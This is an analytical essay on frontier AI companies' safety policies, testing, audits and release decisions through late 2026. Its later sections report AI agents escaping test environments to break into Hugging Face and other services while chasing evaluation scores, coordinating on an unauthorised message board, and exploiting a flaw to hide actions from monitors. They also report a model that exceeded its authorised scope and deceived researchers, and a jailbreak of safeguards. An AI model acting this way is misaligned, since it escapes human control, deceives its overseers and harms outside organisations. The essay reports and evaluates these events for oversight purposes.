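SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, ranks companies' published safety policies by how well they identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for that work. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's questions to grade safety policies, but its own panel did the scoring. The grades run from a B- for Anthropic to an F for DeepSeek and Mistral. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, including their training data, computing power and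 models' effects on society. Wang and colleagues based their method partly on it. The index measures only openness, so a company could score well by fully describing careless practices.

All four depend heavily on what companies choose to make public, a weakness that matters more than these differences. The Future of Life Institute also uses press reports and its survey, but it admits that it cannot check individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

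### What outside testers can see

Some outsiders get access to models before release. In its answers to the institute's survey, OpenAI said that it gives certain testers a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and lets those who need it read the model's step-by-step reasoning. Google DeepMind said it switches off the safety filters relevant to each tester's subject. Both practices matter because a tester who gets only refusals cannot tell what a model can do.

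Two companies reported that the longest continuous access they had given any outside tester was between two and three weeks. That may be too short to find the best way to draw out a dangerous ability. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its own staff sometimes missed basic techniques for doing this.

OpenAI's outside tests also finished only after its employees had been using the model widely. That order makes sense if the main danger is customers misusing the model, but much less sense if the danger is the model escaping its developer's control, because it could do that from inside the company before any outsider had examined it.

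The companies influence what the public learns from these tests. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish anything from before a model's release, and OpenAI has the final say over its system card, the report it publishes with a new model. DeepMind also decides which findings go into its equivalent document. This control does not always distort the results. METR published its own report on an OpenAI model and wrote that the company's review had not changed its conclusions, though readers have to rely on METR's account of this. Some developers, including OpenAI and DeepMind, also offer to pay their testers, which gives testers who want more work a reason to soften criticism.

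In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a system similar to the auditing of company accounts. Shareholders can't inspect a firm's books, so an auditor reads them in confidence and publishes a conclusion. An AI auditor would check a developer's safety claims in the same way. It would examine the whole company, including models that only employees use, because a model can cause harm even if the company never sells it.

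The proposal sorts audits into four levels according to how much the auditor must take on trust:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one particular system.
- Level 2 requires more access to confidential information and an assessment of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
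- Levels 3 and 4 would let auditors take still less for granted. At the highest level they could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical means or the organisation to do this.

Auditors at the higher levels might need to interview staff and see a model's internal workings, its training records, the minutes of safety decisions and the allocation of computing power. Brundage and colleagues also wanted audit findings to expire when a system changes, because a conclusion can go out of date within days. They recommended that a nonprofit supervise the auditors under government-approved standards, modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

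The proposal would address much of what the ratings miss. With that kind of access, an auditor could find out whether OpenAI had a programme for detecting insider threats. Wang and colleagues could only record that it had not mentioned one. As in accounting, though, an auditor who depends on a client's fees may hesitate to criticise the client, and Brundage and colleagues asked for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some of Brundage's group also work for METR and Apollo Research, which already assess developers' models and could gain business from a rule requiring audits. That does not make the argument wrong, and these people are among the few with experience of what developers let outsiders see.

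OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, moved towards this position in September 2026. According to the Romanian news report *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI* (Gândul), he wanted laws or international agreements to set minimum safety thresholds, which independent auditors or government agencies could check before a company scaled up its models further. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI agreed with his warnings but accused OpenAI of saying too little about the concrete reasons for them. Later that month, OpenAI signed an accord at the White House that lets each company choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement Brundage and colleagues worried about.

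### Computing power

How a company allocates its computing power is one of the most useful things an auditor could check, because OpenAI apparently broke a large promise about it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, the job of a new "superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

Fortune (2024) reported in May that OpenAI had never fulfilled the promise. According to its sources, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team that the company was declining its requests for computing power. Other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

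The sources were anonymous, and neither McGrew nor Murati answered Fortune's questions. But Leike, who had just resigned, wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. His account is consistent with the sources', and OpenAI had given a specific number, so this is one of the clearest cases in the record of a frontier developer failing to give safety the resources it had promised.

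Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety's share of its computing power would have shrunk as the company grew, because the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had already secured when it made the promise. If the total later grew tenfold, that amount would make up only 2% of it. A promise to spend a constant share of the total each year would have required far more computing power.

The monitoring OpenAI announced in August 2026 requires about 20% more computing power, and the company was absorbing that cost instead of charging customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the estimate is right, the monitoring is costly, and OpenAI took it on while preparing to sell shares to the public.

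Monitoring does not replace the earlier promise, however. The superalignment team was trying to find ways to control systems far more capable than people, which is the problem the pessimists care about most. Monitoring lets a developer notice when a current model does something it shouldn't. A monitor may catch a clumsy attempt to break out of a test environment, but a much more capable model might understand the monitor and avoid it.

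OpenAI also published unusually detailed figures on how a safety restriction changed its use of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that in the week after the company restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the number of GPUs (the chips that run AI models) assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss.

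These percentages imply that the total number of GPUs fell by roughly 2%. If Astra-class models had 100 GPUs before the restriction, they lost about 59, and other models gained about 50. Since 50 was a rise of 17.2%, the other models must have started with about 290. The total therefore fell from about 390 to about 380.

The restriction therefore slowed OpenAI's work on its most advanced model but left almost none of its hardware idle, so the sacrifice was smaller than a 59% cut suggests. This also weakens the argument that companies would refuse such restrictions because expensive machines would sit unused. The Next Web saw a problem for Pachocki's proposal that companies voluntarily slow down. It argued that OpenAI wanted the restriction to work and still moved computing power to other uses within the company, and that less willing rivals could do the same.

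### Staff and money

Companies disclose even less about their safety staff. The Future of Life Institute asked each company roughly how many full-time technical employees worked on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a chatbot's restrictions. OpenAI listed eight safety teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams, but none of the three said how many people worked on them. Even Anthropic, which has the highest grade in the institute's index, did not give enough information for outsiders to calculate what share of its staff works on safety.

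The only specific figures on OpenAI's long-term safety staff come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who left in April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by that August. He described a steady exodus during the year. Sutskever and Leike were among those who left.

Kokotajlo had quit the company and was criticising it, and people can disagree about which jobs count as AGI safety. Resignations in protest also reduce the number without managers deciding to cut it. Still, losing nearly half of such a small group is a large change, and the departures came soon after managers had reportedly refused the superalignment team the computing power it wanted. Wang and colleagues, studying the same year, found no public evidence that OpenAI had empowered its trust and safety teams, and gave a point on that question only to Google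 and Inflection.

OpenAI kept reorganising its teams. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that the company formed a "mission alignment" team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026, reassigning its members and making its leader "chief futurist". Later in 2026 the company broke up the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Citing Axios, The Next Web also reported that several senior alignment researchers and the head of ethics left that summer.

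A reorganisation is weak evidence on its own. Researchers who join a product team may do the same work there and have more influence over what the company releases. But the product's deadlines may come first, and the researchers no longer have a manager whose only job is to argue for safety. OpenAI was cutting other activities too, including its video app Sora, and had reason to show lower costs before selling shares. Still, the company has now dissolved or split up a safety team more than once, which makes it hard for outsiders to hold anyone there responsible for a long-term programme.

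Any headcount would also need to be compared with the size of the company, because a safety team that stays the same size while the company doubles has lost half its share. The Next Web put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in 2026.

The largest sum OpenAI mentioned in its survey answers comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to the company. The foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of that within a year. One billion dollars is at most 2.5% of the company's annualised revenue. The amount that goes towards keeping advanced AI under control could be much smaller, because the money is also for curing disease, and "resilience" includes industry standards and independent testing as well as safety research.

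## Release decisions from 2023 to mid-2026

A safety check does the most harm to a developer's competitive position when a product is nearly ready, because rivals can use the delay to get ahead. Release decisions are therefore a more direct test of the prediction that developers would press on without serious precautions than written policies or staff numbers are.

According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and withheld it for fear of starting an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive". The claim rests on his word, given more than three years later. If it is true, the decision came too early for mainstreaming to explain it.

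### Anthropic's checks on biological risk

In mid-February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team warned Amodei that without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create biological weapons. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) reported that the company's policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make such a weapon. Until those safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to weaken the model, block some of its answers or not release it.

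Amodei was also closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. The staff who test models for dangerous abilities were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California, so they worked from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. They offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours, but Amodei told them they would not do a good job. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it after a slight delay that Amodei described to Bloomberg as "painful".

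The delay cost little money. By April Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion, which is less than $40 million a week, and customers could keep paying for older models. The rule also never blocked a release, because the tests came out in the company's favour. The episode does show that a chief executive under commercial pressure turned down a faster test that his staff had offered. Amodei is the main source for this account, which reflects well on him.

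Anthropic expected a later model to need the stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, and began preparing them, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards in place. Software filters check users' requests and the model's answers as they appear, and block a narrow class of material useful for making weapons. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights. For example, two people must approve access to them, and the company limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

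In the shorter announcement, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic said that the safeguards would need moderately more computing and that the filters might block some harmless questions. It did not mention a delay. It presented the safeguards as a precaution, since it had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them. But its policy also required them for any model that it could not show to be well below the threshold. TIME reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company could not rule out the model helping a novice terrorist build a far more destructive weapon. If he was right, the policy left Anthropic little choice, and this is one of the better examples of a written rule affecting a product. However, the company had made the matching security standard easier to meet eight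 days earlier, and it kept the option of removing the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a computer. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High risk in biology, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. A model reaches the High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model over it.

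Outside tests gave some support to that caution. SecureBio, which studies biological threats, chose ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It also partly completed a task that would let a criminal get round an established control and obtain a pathogen. Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had not been trained to refuse requests. They thought an inexperienced user would still need laboratory skills, and that the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

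The agent's behaviour apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. It began answering after one short reasoning step instead of searching at length, and it then scored worse than o3 on some questions. Tests this unreliable cannot show that a model is safe, so treating the agent as High was sensible.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, it switched on the safeguards that its framework requires at the High level, but it announced the classification on launch day and reported no delay. Nolan (2025) noted in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* that companies were competing hard to build such agents. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the launch, complained that OpenAI had not said whether its High-level security controls were in place. Outsiders could not have checked such a claim. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological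 threats, was more favourable, and in *Risky Business* it recommended that other developers copy OpenAI's willingness to act before it had proof.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Because criminals could use that ability to break into software that defenders could use it to repair, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cyber defence, through Project Glasswing. About 50 organisations had access when the White House objected to a wider rollout, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

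No rule required this decision. In a footnote to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic stated that the decision did not stem from its safety policy. That policy required the company to assess risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and the company dealt with hacking separately. It could not have kept the model entirely secret, because a data leak had revealed the model's existence in March, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

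Anthropic restricted its own staff far less than its customers. It held an early version of the model back from wide employee use for a 24-hour review, its first such review, to make sure the model would not damage internal systems. Employees got access on 24 February and used the model for six weeks before the public announcement. Anthropic later acknowledged finding oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. It also reported rare cases in which its models took forbidden actions, and rarer ones in which they seemed to hide having done so. The review before employee access lasted one day, though it matters more for preventing loss of control than the limits on customers do.

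On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a public version called Claude Fable 5. It uses the same underlying model but passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, attributed the timing to the company's greater confidence in its safeguards. Fortune pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier.

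The US government then took both new models off the market. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it would have to disable the models for every customer to comply (quoted in Willison 2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In its client guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

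David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that someone had defeated Fable 5's safeguards, that a Chinese group had gained access to the model, and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw. Anthropic replied that the flaw was not serious. Both accounts come from a Tom's Hardware report summarised by AI Catalog, a news digest, and they don't establish who was right. If Sacks was, Anthropic withheld a model in April because of hacking, then refused to fix Fable 5 in June while it was on sale.

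### Launches that came first

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and Sutskever and Leike said the next day that they were leaving. Leike publicly complained that safety had lost out to products, referring to the company's priorities in general. That July, employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risk into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test models before release, but had not said for how long. It denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had already replied to Leike that they did not know when OpenAI would meet its safety standard for future releases, and that it would be acceptable if this delayed them.

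The pressure on testing apparently continued. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That spring OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model enthusiastically agree with almost anything users told it. Days before the withdrawal, an employee had boasted that the company had never shipped an update to its main GPT-4o line so quickly. Users noticed the flattery at once, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to reverse the update, but they would be much less likely to notice a dangerous ability that testers had missed.

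Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the version experimental, and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* described that documentation as light on details. Google had promised the White House that it would report publicly on its models' abilities and risks, and had promised at the Seoul summit to be more open. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was keeping them. The commitments set no deadline for documenting each new model, which made the charge hard to prove.

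xAI had signed the Seoul commitments too. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who also advises xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI published a report in August, after customers had been using the model for over a month. A late report does not prove that a company skipped its tests, but until it appears nobody outside can tell.

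### What announcements and leaks leave out

These cases cannot show how often developers put safety first. Companies usually announce when they hold back a model for safety, because the news may impress customers and regulators, but outsiders learn about rushed tests only if an employee talks. Suppose a developer delays two models for safety and rushes the tests on six others. If it announces both delays and an employee reveals one of the rushed tests, the public record will contain two delays and one rushed test, although rushed tests were three times as common.

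Other gaps in the record support the opposite conclusion. The record misses projects that developers drop in private, and it also misses ordinary launches, because journalists seldom write about tests that went normally. Leaks tend to come from companies whose employees care enough about safety to complain. OpenAI employed many such people, so the public knows a good deal about its arguments over testing. A company with no safety researchers could neglect testing without the public finding out.

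A single case can refute the claim that developers never give anything up, but it doesn't show what they usually do. Observers can, however, measure how often safety reports are missing, because anyone can check on launch day whether one is available. Checking every major model would give a fair rate for each company, though the rate would measure how promptly companies publish rather than how well they test.

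### Other reasons to hold a model back

Anthropic's limits on Mythos have attracted more suspicion about motives than any other case of restraint. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that sceptics wondered whether Anthropic was limiting the model because it could not handle the demand. Its service had become known for poor reliability, and some outside analyses suggested that Mythos was less of an advance than the company implied. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a Permanent Underclass* described limited computing power as probably at least as important as safety. Government officials also doubted that Anthropic could handle the demand. The White House objected when Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to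 70 companies* gave computing power and security as the reasons. Anthropic answered that "Compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

A shortage of computing power would explain why Anthropic limited the number of customers, but not why it limited what they could do. A company that is only short of chips can raise its price or start a waiting list. It doesn't need to restrict customers to using the model for defence, or to build filters for questions about hacking before selling it more widely. Still, if the shortage meant Anthropic could not have served many more customers that spring, the company gave up less revenue than it seemed to.

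Another possible explanation for the limited release is that Anthropic wanted to win security customers. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Any AI company would want such customers, and they included the National Security Agency. According to The Next Web, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk only weeks before because the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Helping the government protect its networks gave Anthropic a way to repair the relationship. This explains why Anthropic chose these partners, but not why it limited the release, since it could have sold the model to everyone else at the same time.

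Anthropic also had legal and financial reasons for caution. A company preparing to sell shares would not want criminals to use its newest product in a large attack, since victims might sue and investors might be scared off. Outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered. But this motive fits poorly with Anthropic's decision to publish a long account of the model's abilities and of faults in its own testing, because anyone suing the company later could use that account as evidence.

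Others saw a sales technique. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, described it as "Scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. Fable 5's release two months later fits his description, but it also fits what Anthropic wrote in April, that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, found the security risks credible and thought the extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, in the business newsletter Stratechery, argued that the later release had ordinary economic reasons and that the way the company justified itself had provoked its critics.

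Safety is the best explanation for the details of the Mythos restriction. But Anthropic may have had several reasons to wait and acted on all of them, so the case does not show what it would do if safety were the only one.

### Which decisions were costly

| Decision | Promise in play | Cost to the developer | Who confirms it | Costly action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches GPT-4o after about a week of catastrophic risk tests, May 2024 | White House promise to test before release | None | Unnamed employees; OpenAI denies cutting corners | No |
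| Anthropic tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost a week, February 2025 | Its safety policy | A short delay | Amodei | Yes, but small |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety documentation, March 2025 | White House and Seoul promises | None at launch | Anyone could see that it was missing | No |
| Anthropic adds stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Its safety policy | Some computing power and some blocked harmless questions | Anthropic | Yes, but small |
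| xAI releases Grok 4 without a safety report, July 2025 | Seoul promise | None at launch | Anyone could see that it was missing | No |
| OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High risk, July 2025 | Its safety policy | Undisclosed; no reported delay | OpenAI; outside testers confirm only the model's abilities | Not shown |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None | Nine weeks without general sales of its best model | Anthropic; US officials, who opposed wider access | Yes, though the amount is disputed |

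The government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, so the loss of about two and a half weeks of sales is not evidence that the company was willing to make a sacrifice.

The largest voluntary sacrifice before July 2026 was Anthropic's restraint over Mythos, the one case in which no promise required it. The written policies led to extra tests and filters, which matter, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported that its policy had kept a finished model off the market for more than a few days. Careful managers could go well beyond their rules, as Anthropic's did, but new managers could end that restraint without breaking any promise.

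Rivals did not immediately undo the effect of the Mythos restriction, although "AGI Ruin" would lead one to expect them to. According to Axios, by June 2026 OpenAI was also giving only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models. Competitors can agree more easily to hold back hacking tools than to halt development, because each can still sell its model's other capabilities. Anthropic is the only developer in these cases that clearly gave up time or revenue, and by Amodei's account it had been willing to do so since 2022. The cases are therefore better evidence about Anthropic than about a change across the industry.

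## The security breaches of July 2026 and the slowdowns that followed

Soares argued in 2022 that warning shots probably wouldn't change much, and Hobbhahn imagined the public forgetting an AI disaster within a week. Neither forecast had a strong test before July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped and broke into another company's systems. Over the next five months, OpenAI paused training twice and dropped a model it had planned to sell. Anthropic slowed some of its own work, and the heads of both companies asked for limits on the whole industry. These steps count against Soares's forecast only if the developers took them because of the breaches and lost something by doing so.

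### What the agents did

An AI agent is a program in which a model works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was testing how well agents running on unreleased models could hack. Between 11 and 13 July, some of these agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They also got into four other services that OpenAI did not name, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI learned of the breach only after Hugging Face had made it public, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*.

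METR published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Nobody had told them to carry out the attack, so the incident was closer to a loss of control than to misuse.

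Unlike the AI in Bostrom's story, these agents behaved badly while people could still stop them. They were pursuing a test score, and nothing METR reported suggests that they wanted to overpower anyone, but for days their developer had lost track of what they were doing.

In late July Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking for these tests, and that in one case an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. Amodei later wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry.

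More cases came to light as OpenAI reviewed its records. The Brazilian magazine Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reported that OpenAI's agents had also reached websites of US federal agencies and an Australian government portal for health statistics. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The breaches happened repeatedly, though nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

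### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI wrote in August that immediately after the incident it had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work in which they could execute code. It added that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards its successes. OpenAI kept the largest reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

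OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. Besides the breach, OpenAI was responding to early signs that Astra might reach its Critical threshold, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported. OpenAI might have slowed down for Astra even without the Hugging Face breach, though probably later and for less time.

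The Free Press Journal reported that the breach delayed Astra's release by several weeks while OpenAI rebuilt its safety tools. OpenAI began selling the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It limited the most powerful hacking functions to a small group of trusted security defenders, and within days opened the rest of the model to all paying customers except those on the cheapest plan. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* quoted Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, saying that the company must be willing "to slow down or withhold further scaling" when it lacked confidence in safety.

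He had to act on this within three weeks. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them internally with tools. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The restarted models had no internet access.

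Eleven days is short, but OpenAI found problems in that time. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used and errors in services it ran. Some agents reached the live internet. OpenAI said it fixed these weaknesses and found no easy escape route that an agent could also have hidden from its monitors. The result supports the pause and is alarming, because two months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's environments still had holes that its own models could find.

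Some questions remained after the restart. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

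OpenAI later wrote that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", but gave no figure. The pause did not stop its product launches. The company released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week after the incident, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

### The model OpenAI did not release

Gangwar summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions reliably, acted beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, who leads its work on safety systems, said the model was better than its predecessors in some respects but fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users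 what work it had done.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that the company had scrapped the update and was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in its place. Some later accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra's fate mention restricted access, but OpenAI applied that restriction to the hacking functions of the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra.

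The cancellation therefore delayed OpenAI by two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October the cancelled model would have launched. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra during that time. But no developer in the record before July had publicly dropped a nearly finished flagship model because the model disobeyed. Disobedience is much closer to what the pessimists feared than help with hacking or bioweapons is.

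Another plausible motive is commercial. Businesses pay for agents that work on their files and accounts, and a customer whose agent opens applications without permission will complain or leave. OpenAI had also just promised regulators and the public that it would be careful. Any of these reasons would have justified the decision. Customers and safety researchers wanted the same thing, so the company did not have to choose between them.

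### Anthropic's first pause

Anthropic reported its own slowdown on 31 August. According to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside testers and had for several weeks paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Press reports made the pause sound broader. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a pause in the training of unreleased models and compared it with OpenAI's.

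Anthropic also paused work on new product features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. Because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, pausing features may have cost it more than limiting training did. Axios observed that both companies were slowing or staggering some work, "but neither is stopping."

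### The September agreement

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face breach had convinced him that a more capable, equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet by turning its computers into a network it controlled.

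He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR's, continuing access like that of its employees. They check whether it follows its safety rules and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
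- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought democracies could slow down only as far as American companies' lead over Chinese ones allowed, because a longer delay would let developers linked to the Chinese government pull ahead.

Leaders of rival companies agreed with the essay the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter but stayed out of the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed ninety minutes later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that evening that the direction was correct, though the details needed working through.

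In an interview the day before, Altman had given up OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public in 2026, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Outsiders can see that the sale did not happen. The decision did not leave OpenAI short of money, since by November it was raising funds privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Sacks, the former White House adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they waited, he wrote, their statements would prove to be an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour or an election-season trick. Berkowitz also thought that visibly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it disliked.

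Amodei also defended his opposition to the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. The models of that time could hardly act in the world and could not deceive anyone effectively, so he thought studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument works for alignment research, which needs capable models to study, but it is weaker for security, because a company can learn to separate a test network from the internet before it has dangerous models to test. Errors in that separation contributed to the breaches at both companies.

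### The essays of 30 November

On the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Anthropic and OpenAI published essays within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei detailed Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks. The company moved pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The pause in general releases would last until Anthropic could detect misuse better.

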